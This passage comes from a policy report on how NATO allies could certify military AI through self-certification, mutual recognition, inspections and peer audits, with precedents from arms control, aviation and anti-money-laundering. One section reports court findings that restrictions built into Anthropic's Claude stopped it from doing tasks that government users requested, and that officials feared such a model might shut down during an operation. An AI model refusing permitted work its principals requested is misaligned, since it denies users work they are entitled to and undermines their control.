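The chance of drawing at least one deficient system is therefore about 69%.

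That figure assumes inspectors recognise every deficiency in the systems they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 42%. Even perfect inspectors would have to examine 18 of the 50 systems to have a 90% chance of finding one. If only one system were deficient, ten inspections would have a 20% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues note the same limit in arms control generally, where random sampling may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

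Inspecting a sample is also much more likely to reveal that a problem exists than to find all of it. The chance that the ten inspections would include all five deficient systems is about 1 in 8,400. If the inspectors found a deficient system, they would need the right to inspect more systems.

The inspectors must make the random selection themselves, from a complete list. If A could leave its five worst systems off the list, the inspectors would have no chance of finding them, however many others they examined. Allies could prevent this by relying only on systems that appear on the list. They might also reserve some inspections for systems that help select targets, and choose the rest at random so that A could not safely neglect any system.

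### Nuclear inspections before and after 1991

Inspectors who see only what a state declares can miss what it leaves out, as they did with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, much of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in place. They had no effective way to search for undeclared activities.

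After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider access in Iraq. Inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, part of it at Tuwaitha, in buildings they had not inspected before. Iraq continued to obstruct them. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying away enrichment equipment.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a model for stronger inspection agreements. States that adopt it declare more of their nuclear research and manufacturing, and inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. They may also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear material. To protect commercial secrets, the protocol allows managed access, which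 limits what inspectors can see. Adoption is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought such an agreement into force.

For A's module, the equivalent of an undeclared building would be a failed test run missing from the log, or an uncertified version on some of B's drones. Inspectors who read only the documents A had prepared could miss both. They would need the right to search the laboratory's computer records and to choose which drones to examine.

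The IAEA also uses seals and cameras so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened a container since their last visit. A protected log of software hashes could similarly show whether a drone's software has changed. The drone would record the hash of its software at each take-off, and B would send the inspectors a single combined hash of the log every day.

### Conventional arms inspections in Europe

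In 1990, 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and required states to exchange detailed lists of where they kept them. Inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in a country, but named the site they wanted to see only once they were there. The host then had up to nine hours to take them to it.

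Hosts could cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to sensitive points, but they had to declare whether they were hiding any weapons that the treaty limited. Inspectors therefore did not need to know what was inside a tank. The system worked well enough that states destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the mid-1990s and had considerable confidence in the results.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe failed when relations worsened. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it among several abandoned agreements and notes that Russia also suspended the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*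 describes a sharp decline in post-Cold War transparency arrangements.

The Vienna Document, a separate European agreement on military transparency, required states to announce large exercises at least 42 days ahead, except when they ordered their troops to exercise without warning. Russia held many large snap exercises, so it could move substantial forces without the usual notice. An AI agreement could create a similar loophole if it exempted urgent updates from inspection without limiting how often a state could call an update urgent.

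### NATO's evaluations of national units

For decades, allied forces have let foreign officers assess them. During the Cold War, multinational teams carried out tactical evaluations of NATO air bases, often without official warning. They ordered a base to act as if war had begun, then graded how quickly its staff armed aircraft, protected themselves from gas and repaired damage. British stations rehearsed with their own exercises, called Minevals and Maxevals. Rehearsing made the evaluations less of a surprise but left the bases readier for war, which was the evaluations' purpose.

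NATO still evaluates units and headquarters against common standards. In a similar programme for partner countries outside the alliance, a unit first assesses itself and NATO evaluators then check the result. Self-certification and inspection can thus support each other, because the unit does most of the work and the evaluators can concentrate on whether its account is accurate.

States probably accept these evaluations because the evaluators judge performance and have little need to examine secret technology. An evaluator can watch a crew use a radar without opening it. Governments also usually keep the detailed results confidential, and passing helps a unit take part in NATO operations.

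B's drone unit may be the easiest place to begin inspecting military AI. A visiting evaluation team could run the exercises with false labels itself, test the off switch and check the software hash. C would learn how B's people use the module, and A would not have to reveal any training images. The team would learn little about why the module made mistakes, so someone would still have to inspect A's laboratory or rerun its tests.

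### How inspections could fail

A state may refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea after its analysis of plutonium samples contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is less fair to an ally, which may be refusing in order to protect another state's images. Allies could instead agree that a refusal suspends the certificate for the affected use until inspectors gain access. B would then stop relying on the module for that use, without anyone having to accuse A of lying.

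Hosts can also use the time before a visit to hide evidence. In 2003 Iran delayed the IAEA's request to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. When inspectors returned in August, they found the building extensively renovated. Samples still revealed traces of enriched uranium. A deleted file may leave no such trace, and B could reinstall the certified software on a drone in minutes. The 36 hours' notice that suited tank inspections would be far too long. Daily hashes would help, because inspectors could ask in May which version a particular drone carried on 3 March. To deceive them, B would have had to falsify the log in March, before it knew what they would ask.

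Finding enough inspectors would be difficult. Ten inspections a year in each of NATO's 32 members would total 320. If each inspection took four people two weeks, the work would occupy 64 specialists for 40 weeks a year. That is more than the 46 staff left in the Pentagon's operational test office after its 2025 cut. The inspectors would need security clearances and knowledge of both machine learning and military operations, and technology companies could offer many of them higher pay.

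Political pressure can soften the findings of even a skilled inspection team. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. This is a partisan account of how the United States treats opponents, but a government could be similarly reluctant to call out an ally because it wants to protect the alliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, despite public accusations of cheating.

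Ratings can become too lenient when evaluators also want a unit to succeed, as the coalition in Afghanistan showed. Coalition officers who trained Afghan army and police units also rated their progress. In 2011 the coalition changed its highest rating from "independent" to "independent with advisors", and the US Government Accountability Office later found that this was partly responsible for an increase in the number of units at the top level. An AI inspectorate would be under similar pressure if its members came from ministries that were waiting for the module. Publishing the grading rules in advance and recording any disagreement within the team would make a convenient change easier to notice.

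Finally, users may keep relying on an approval after the software has changed. If the software is updated every two weeks and inspected once a year, the inspectors' rerun would cover one version out of 26. Their report should therefore identify the version by its hash and lapse under the same recertification rule as A's certificate. Findings about A's staff and methods could reasonably remain valid for longer.

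### What states have accepted so far

The latest broad agreement on military AI is the *Pathways to Action*, a text from the February 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. It invites states to explore voluntary "visits or exchanges" at facilities or centres of excellence, but only "where feasible and consistent with national security". These visits fall well short of inspections because the host decides what its guests see. C's specialists might tour A's laboratory without having any right to read the test log or run the module.

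The text is more useful on national testing. It calls for certification where appropriate, for records that cover a system's whole life, and for states to link each system to the uses they have tested it for. States that followed this advice would create many of the documents inspectors need. The experts from rival states whose work CNAS summarises went slightly further, recommending that governments publish parts of their testing processes and consider which practices could support a binding agreement and how it might be enforced.

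UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons seemed a more likely source of formal verification. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement.

Those elements do not appear to include any right to verify compliance. The chair of the GGE on LAWS summarised the adopted elements at a preparatory meeting a week later. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair listed a description of the weapons, legal rules, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but did not mention inspections or any other outside check. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft,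 encouraged states to share their legal review practices voluntarily and told them to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents.

Even supporters of strict rules focused on matters other than verification. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft for requiring tests in realistic and variable environments, as well as predictability, reliability and traceability. It recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It did not propose a way to verify compliance with either.

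Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye, a NATO member, said that nobody should read it as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it suggests that A's design and training records would be among the hardest things to inspect, even within the alliance.

Verification would be technically difficult too. A software setting may determine whether a drone attacks only targets its operator selects or chooses its own. An inspector who looked at the drone in a hangar could not tell how its crew would use it. The new description of an autonomous weapon also covers weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that parts of a sensor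 network might count as components simply because they could contribute to an attack. On that reading, A's module could fall within the description even on an unarmed drone, if the module's labels fed an autonomous weapon elsewhere. Inspectors would then have to examine the whole network, whose parts may belong to several states.

In November the convention's parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the elements. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, in the early hours of 21 November, a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol became a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions also disappeared. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards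 whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any party could block an inspection clause. Allies that want to inspect one another's systems before that decision would have to negotiate the right among themselves.

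## What happens when allies no longer share the same principles?

Self-certification, mutual recognition and inspection all depend on allies sharing a set of written requirements and interpreting them in much the same way. Otherwise, a certificate shows only that a system met the requirements as one state understood them.

NATO's governability principle calls for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but does not specify who should have that ability. Suppose the company in State A that makes the recognition module can disable it remotely on every drone. A's assessors consider this a safety feature, because the company could within minutes withdraw a version that mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles. B's assessors consider it a defect, because a technical fault or a commercial dispute could leave B's drones without labels mid-mission. They consider a module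 governable only if B's own operators control it.

A could honestly certify the module with the remote switch, and B could do the same for a version without it. Both certificates would describe the module as governable, so C's commander could not tell from that word whether the labels might suddenly stop.

Differences in how allies interpret their principles matter more when their systems work as a single chain. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines a shared network in which one ally requires a person to authorise every attack and another lets machines attack within an approved area. If one ally's sensor finds a target, another's network passes it on and a third's munition strikes it, responsibility could fall on the state that owns the munition, the state whose data cued it, or the commander who configured the network.

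Oktenli proposes that each state declare its rule in a form software can read. The network would then apply the strictest rule and log which one it used. Certifiers could test whether it did so, whereas they cannot test a system against the word "governability". But the strictest rule might leave too little time to stop an incoming missile, and states may not want to reveal a rule that an adversary could exploit. The problem the proposal addresses is foreseeable but has not yet caused a known incident.

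### The US memorandum of June 2026

The disagreement over who holds the switch has some basis in current policy. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that also ordered the update of Directive 3000.09. It sets AI policy for the US armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to adoption and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". They should also use several suppliers, so that no single company becomes indispensable.

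The memorandum uses its own terms for assurance, requiring all AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The comparison below lists these terms and the memorandum's other requirements beside NATO's six principles.

| NATO principle | Closest requirement in NSPM-11 | What matches and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | AI must operate in accordance with applicable laws, government policies and guidance | Close match, though the memorandum does not mention international or humanitarian law by name |
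| Responsibility and accountability | Commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level of command | Close match, though the duties it lists mainly protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties |
| Explainability and traceability | Controllability includes the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes | Mostly missing: nothing requires an output to be understandable or its sources to be on record |
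| Reliability | Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Match. Robustness arguably goes further than NATO's requirement to test within defined uses |
| Governability | Controllability includes taking corrective action. Steerability means shaping a system's internal behaviour to pursue set objectives | Match in aim, but with no explicit requirement for an off switch |
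| Bias mitigation | Agencies must not use AI to "embed ideological bias" | Similar word, different meaning: nothing covers unintended gaps in training data |

The last row could easily mislead an ally. An American reviewer could confirm that A's module has no ideological bias without comparing its error rates for different kinds of civilian vehicle. The gap on traceability may be smaller in practice. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles include traceability, and the latest public version of Directive 3000.09 applies those principles to weapons. However, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive.

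The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. It also bars suppliers from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. NATO's principles have no equivalent rule. Under the memorandum, a remote switch controlled by A's company would be unacceptable in a system that US forces relied on, even if A's assessors considered the switch useful.

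The ban on unapproved changes would help any certifier, because it would stop a company from quietly replacing a tested model on its own servers. But the memorandum protects only American forces. B would need the same clause in its own contract, and a US supplier might be unable to promise B uninterrupted service because it must obey US export controls.

Trump also ordered defence and intelligence leaders to submit standard TEVV methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The methods should cover how to verify that high-security AI systems conform to requirements and how to keep them in working order. They could be valuable to allies, because two states can count the vehicles a system misses in the same way even if they disagree about how many misses are acceptable. But the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", and some methods may be secret. It mentions engaging allies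 only once, in an order to share findings about threatening foreign AI.

### Speed and "any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026) had set a faster pace in a strategy dated 9 January. In it, the department told its leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and will make this a primary criterion when it buys models. If an ally's certifiers began testing a model on the day of its release and needed six weeks, American forces could already have been using it for 12 days by the time the tests ended.

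The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers", alongside contracting, hiring and restrictions on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Much of the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI is policy, so the Board could in principle waive parts of it. The Senate committee's plan to write the review of autonomous weapons into law therefore matters more to allies, because the Board could not waive a review required by statute.

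Some of this acceleration could be harmless or even useful. The strategy promotes "reciprocity" for authorisations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network. If one part of the department has approved a system, another could accept that approval instead of repeating the work. This is mutual recognition within a single department, where everyone answers to the same secretary.

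The strategy also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Suppliers could then no longer forbid particular lawful uses. Defense One (2026) interprets this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one.

A certificate covers only the conditions of use that testers examined, while a contract can permit other uses. A contract might let the Pentagon use A's module to select targets even though A tested it only for counting lorries. That use could be lawful without any evidence that the module can do it reliably. The Pentagon could still confine a system to tested uses under such a contract, but an ally that saw only the contract would not know whether it had.

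### The dispute with Anthropic

According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After months of talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 under two different laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintains AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons.

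The courts have disagreed about the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The judge found that the government had no "articulable basis" to believe the company would sabotage its model (Fortune, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought in November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels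 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

The dispute was mainly about whether a company or the government decides how forces use a model. Most allies would probably side with Washington on that question, since NATO's principle of responsibility assumes that states and their commanders answer for the use of force. Few defence ministries would want a foreign company to decide which missions they may carry out.

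But the case also shows how the same test result can count for or against a system. If a model refuses to choose a target by itself, an American tester could record a failure, while a tester from an ally that forbids such use could record that the safeguard worked. Certifiers therefore need to list each built-in restriction and who can remove it. A supplier might keep a restriction for one customer and lift it for another, so two allies could test different systems under the same product name.

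An ally could also lose the basis for a certificate because of a dispute it has no part in. Suppose it has certified an American contractor's planning assistant that runs on Claude. The contractor might switch to another company's model to keep its Pentagon business, and offer the ally the new version too. The ally would then have to start its tests again.

### The A Coruña summit

Less than four weeks after the Pentagon issued its strategy, 85 states attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. The summit's text, *Pathways to Action*, asks states to build TEVV requirements into their military doctrine and procurement and, where appropriate, to certify systems against requirements proportionate to their intended benefits and risks. It also asks states to consider assessing risks before they deploy a system and to update those assessments as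 the system, its surroundings and the threats change.

This is more specific about what states should do than NATO's principles are, but it contains no pass marks and does not assign certification to any body. It also acknowledges that AI may advance faster than the methods for assuring it.

At the close of the summit, 35 states endorsed REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports 40 endorsements by 26 February, and the Spanish foreign ministry's undated list has 45. More than 60 states had endorsed the text of the 2024 summit. The United States, which endorsed the texts of both earlier summits, did not endorse this one, and neither did China.

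The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The missing allies are the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. A missing name does not prove that a state objects to the text. Delegates told reporters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). An adviser on the process said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not accept any.

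### How the United States explains its position

The US government does not appear to have published its reasons for staying out of the A Coruña text. The closest explanation dates from late 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It told the UN committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It also warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported.

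That argument fits the REAIM text less well, because REAIM is not a UN body and its text leaves every decision to national governments. But American officials have also given broader reasons. In NSPM-11, Trump argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The memorandum bases trust in the US military on an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, those leaders should decide how to balance speed and safety, not a company or an international body.

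The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) also argues on humanitarian grounds that secure and robust AI will reduce unintentional harm by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield. This is plausible for a system like A's module, which might spot civilian vehicles that a tired analyst would miss. But it depends on how often the module is wrong, which testing would have to establish.

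### How far apart are the allies in practice?

In a brief published on 24 November 2026, the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, argues that competition with China led the United States to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy (ICDS, 2026). Europeans had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. ICDS contrasts an American preference for speed with a European focus on integrating AI safely, transparently and accountably. It still urges Europeans to deploy military AI faster and to build an AI industry that does not depend on the United States.

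The policy documents also support a less alarming reading. NSPM-11 requires rigorous testing, compliance with the law and accountable commanders. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promises to get advanced AI to the forces "while ensuring their responsible use". There is no public sign that the United States has withdrawn from NATO's six principles. Americans and Europeans also share an interest in weapons that hit their intended targets, since American and European troops could die if a system failed.

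European governments have also become more concerned with speed, and endorsed NATO's plan to bring new products into service within 24 months. In its 2026 digital strategy, the alliance promised only "consideration for" the principles when it uses AI in its digital services. An outsider who read only the texts might conclude that all the allies were loosening their commitments, the United States most of all.

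Critics doubt that the American safeguards will have much effect. The US privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights as "lip service". The cuts to the Pentagon's test office give allies a more concrete reason for concern.

The claim that practice has changed little is therefore reasonable but unproven. Allies could learn more by comparing how long testers had, how many faults they found, and whether the Barrier Removal Board waived any of their requirements for similar Pentagon systems before and after January 2026. The Pentagon has not published this information, but if it showed little difference between the two periods, the change would be mostly one of language.

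European law does not provide a replacement text, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A's module would fall outside the Act if only armed forces used it, but a version for border police could fall within it. NATO and the EU are also developing separate approaches to defence AI. GLOBSEC, a think tank based in Slovakia, considers "unmanaged decoupling" between the two organisations the greatest risk, because it could leave allied forces less ready in a crisis.

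### What divergence does to each arrangement

Self-certification is the easiest to continue, since each state already applies the principles in its own way, but its certificates become harder to interpret. If the United States certified a system as robust and controllable, another ally would have to work out which of NATO's principles those terms covered. If the certificate also included plain facts, such as who can disable the system, the ally could compare them with its own rules whether or not it agreed with the American ones.

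Losing shared principles damages mutual recognition more, because a state that accepts another's certificate also accepts its judgement of what is good enough. B could still recognise US test data, which do not depend on a shared definition of responsible use. It could also accept the US findings on reliability and carry out its own checks on traceability and unintended bias. This would take more work than full recognition, but much less than starting again.

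A more serious obstacle would arise if the two sets of rules conflicted. A supplier can keep extra training records for B without breaking any US rule. But if the US required a system that the company could not disable, and B required one with a remote switch, the supplier would have to make two versions and test each separately.

Inspectors do not need shared principles to compare a hash or count the runs in a test log. But if they find that an American system attacks any vehicle of a listed type within an approved area, they need a common rule to decide whether that is a fault. Without one, they could report what the system does and leave each ally to judge it.

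Inspectors may also find it harder to get access. A government that objects to international control over AI seems unlikely to let foreign inspectors decide whether it may field a system. It might still accept a visit from a close ally that wanted only to verify test results.

### Could a smaller group certify among themselves?

The 24 allies on the Spanish list could form a certification group without waiting for the other eight. They have endorsed the same recent text, and most have worked together for decades. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) describes a similar option for European defence, an ad hoc coalition of willing states that includes Ukraine. It would be more flexible than NATO or the EU, but its lack of central planning could be damaging in a crisis. A certification group would face the same trade-off. It could agree on requirements quickly but would need staff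 and a secure place to keep shared test images.

Shared principles would not make the group's certifiers competent. If each of the 24 had the same illustrative 5% chance of being lax as before, and their failings were independent, the chance of at least one lax body would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

compared with 81% for all 32 allies. The group would still have to check its members' work.

Endorsing the A Coruña text would also be a poor condition for membership. Latvia and Estonia are not listed as endorsing it, yet they host two of the six ranges that are due to test equipment for NATO's innovation badge. A better condition would be that an ally adopts the group's test requirements and opens its certifying body to the other members.

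Dependence on American systems would be the group's main weakness. A US defence company might have less reason to meet European demands than Boeing had over the 737 MAX, because the Pentagon will often be its larger customer. If the group's members bought together, they could write their requirements into a shared contract and would be harder to ignore. That would work best for new purchases, since for systems already in service they might have to accept whatever records the supplier was willing to show them.

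The other allies could still retest any American module they hold and restrict its use based on the results. But they might not learn how the developers chose the training data, so they could certify the module's measured performance but not its traceability.

Even that would be impossible if B received only the output of a system that American forces operated. C's commander could not sensibly refuse an American missile warning just because the group had not certified the software behind it. But C could require such information to be clearly marked as coming from a source the group had not tested, and it could compare past warnings with what happened.

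The United States can also withdraw its support. Fix and Fiott report that in October 2026 it suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, particularly early warnings of ballistic missiles. Losing updates for an American module would affect an ally more slowly. The module might keep working, but it would gradually become outdated as new vehicles and camouflage appeared, and its certificate would lapse if nobody could retest and correct it.

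The group could reduce that risk by certifying alternatives in advance, starting with tasks that European companies' systems can already perform, such as recognising vehicles. Replacing the most advanced general-purpose models would be much harder, because American companies make most of them. For the foreseeable future, the group could issue full certificates for its own systems and narrower ones for American systems that it can test. Its members would have to rely on American assurances for the systems it cannot test.

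## Can the three arrangements be combined?

Allies can use different arrangements for different systems. Self-certification is quick but reveals little about a system. Mutual recognition takes longer and reveals more, and inspection is the slowest and reveals the most.

| | Self-certification | Mutual recognition | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state that builds or fields the system | That state's certifying body, if partners accept its certificates. If they accept only test results, each partner decides | The inspectors, or the certifying state after they report |
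| What the state discloses | The certificate and whatever else it chooses | Test results, or the workings of its certifying body | Records, staff and the system itself, within agreed limits |
| Cost | Low for the certifying state, high for an ally that wants to check | Moderate: partners examine certifying bodies but repeat fewer tests | High: specialists, travel and secure test rooms |
| Speed | Hours or days for an urgent update | Fast once partners trust the certifying body, slow before that | Usually weeks |
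| Typical failure | Officials approve what they want to field (Nimrod) | One weak certifier misleads every partner (737 MAX, diesel cars) | Inspectors miss what the host leaves out (Iraq before 1991) |
| Best remedy | Independent testers at home and published refusal rates | Retests of a random sample on new data | Short notice, and a random choice from a complete list |

Allies could combine the arrangements by choosing one for each system according to what it does, provided they also have a way to check the bodies that issue the certificates. State A could certify its own payroll software, since few allies would pay for foreign inspectors to examine it, but most would want more than A's word before accepting a munition that picks its own targets.

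### Peer audit

In a peer audit, specialists from partner states examine how a state certifies its systems, rather than the systems themselves. They would assess whether A's certifiers do careful work, but would not decide whether A's recognition module deserved its certificate.

Military airworthiness authorities already examine one another in a similar way, but they do so when a particular partner needs recognition. A full programme would audit every member against the same questions, including members that would rather not be audited. Governments have run such programmes for decades in civil aviation and against money laundering.

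### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors do not certify aircraft or airlines. They ask whether a state has adequate laws, qualified staff, regular surveillance and a working process for fixing safety problems. The list of questions in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 entries. A state's score is

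(satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

so a state that satisfies 450 of 600 applicable questions scores 75%.

This formula gives every question the same weight. A certifying body for military AI could satisfy 95 of 100 questions and still be unreliable if it failed one because a procurement official could overrule its testers. ICAO calculates a separate score for priority questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety, and an AI audit would need a similar score.

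ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* shows that the average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Scores rose most for the foundations of oversight, such as laws, staff and technical guidance, by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems rose by an average of only about 3.7 points.

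In repeat audits, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39 (44%), by an average of 15. ICAO considers this evidence that the programme works, but the falls also mean that a good result can quickly become out of date. Follow-up visits can encourage repairs. After correcting faults, South Africa raised its score from 91.23% in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to Deneys' *South Africa 8th globally civil aviation safety*.

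Fatal accidents have become less frequent since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and nobody has isolated the effect of the audits.

ICAO announces each year's schedule the previous June, which gives states plenty of time to prepare, but some then ask for a delay. ICAO (2025) reports that states made such requests for about 30% of its parallel security audits between 2022 and 2024, many of them too late for ICAO to send the team elsewhere. At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns remained unresolved in six states.

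ICAO originally visited every member on a fixed cycle, most recently of six years. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) criticised this system for its cost and for giving every state the same attention. ICAO now chooses states partly by risk. Allies could do the same, visiting a state early if it suddenly lost testers or if its certifying body's independence changed.

An audit of national oversight can also miss a dangerous product. ICAO's audit programme had been running for about 18 years when the US Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX.

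### Money-laundering evaluations

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF and nine regional bodies together cover 205 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. Experts from member governments evaluate one another's countries. The assessors study documents, visit the country and draft a report. Independent reviewers read the draft, and the country can comment on it and meet the assessors. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* states that only the assessors decide which ratings to propose. They then present the report to the plenary, a meeting of all the members.

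FinIntegrity (2026) describes a process that takes more than a year, and its results feed into FATF's "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. A bad rating can be very expensive. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) explains that, in extreme cases, badly rated countries lose access to routine international payments and struggle to import food and medicine.

That pressure appears to have improved the rules. By 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But many still had trouble investigating major cross-border cases or stopping criminals from using anonymous companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022). In aviation, too, laws improved more than enforcement. Auditors of an AI certifying body should therefore spend more time on its past decisions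 than on its written procedures.

High stakes also encourage bargaining. The University of Sussex's *Whitewashing the UK* cites an investigation into the November 2018 plenary, where the United Kingdom got its ratings in three areas raised from "substantial" to "high". The changes may have corrected real mistakes, but smaller countries might not have been able to get them. In an alliance, A could put similar pressure on states that buy its weapons or depend on its intelligence. Publishing the assessors' proposed ratings beside the final ones would at least show any changes.

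FATF's evaluations are infrequent. The Paypers' *FATF concludes plenary, marks milestones on evaluations and monitoring* notes that the fourth round ended in 2024 with reports that included Argentina, last assessed in 2010. Assessors plan to visit the United Kingdom in June 2027, almost nine years after the 2018 plenary. RUSI's *Opening the Door* adds that a British official took over the FATF presidency in July 2026, so the country will be preparing for its evaluation while leading the organisation. If allies audited certifying bodies only once a decade, they could rely for years on one that had lost most of its expertise.

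### A design with three tiers

Peer audit would support a design that applies stricter checks to more dangerous uses. Canada's government already does something similar for civil software. It assesses automated systems when it buys them, places each in one of four impact levels and publishes the results. GC REAIM, an international expert commission that the Dutch government launched, describes the Canadian scheme in *Responsible by Design* (2025) and recommends that the depth of a military risk assessment match the level of concern.

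A would self-certify its logistics and office tools, such as software that forecasts demand for spare parts. Mistakes would mostly affect A, and its staff could usually correct them. There are also too many such tools for outsiders to examine. A would still list each tool, with its use and version, in a register that allies can read. If allied forces came to depend on a tool, for example to supply their artillery with shells, it would move up a tier.

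Systems that inform a person who then decides what to do could be certified through mutual recognition with sample retesting. Self-certification is not enough because other allies may rely on the output, but the person has a chance to catch an error, so partners would not need to inspect every system. They would audit the certifying country's certification body, accept its certificates, and retest a random 15% of the systems on data that country had never seen. The retests should include exercises that test whether users catch false outputs.

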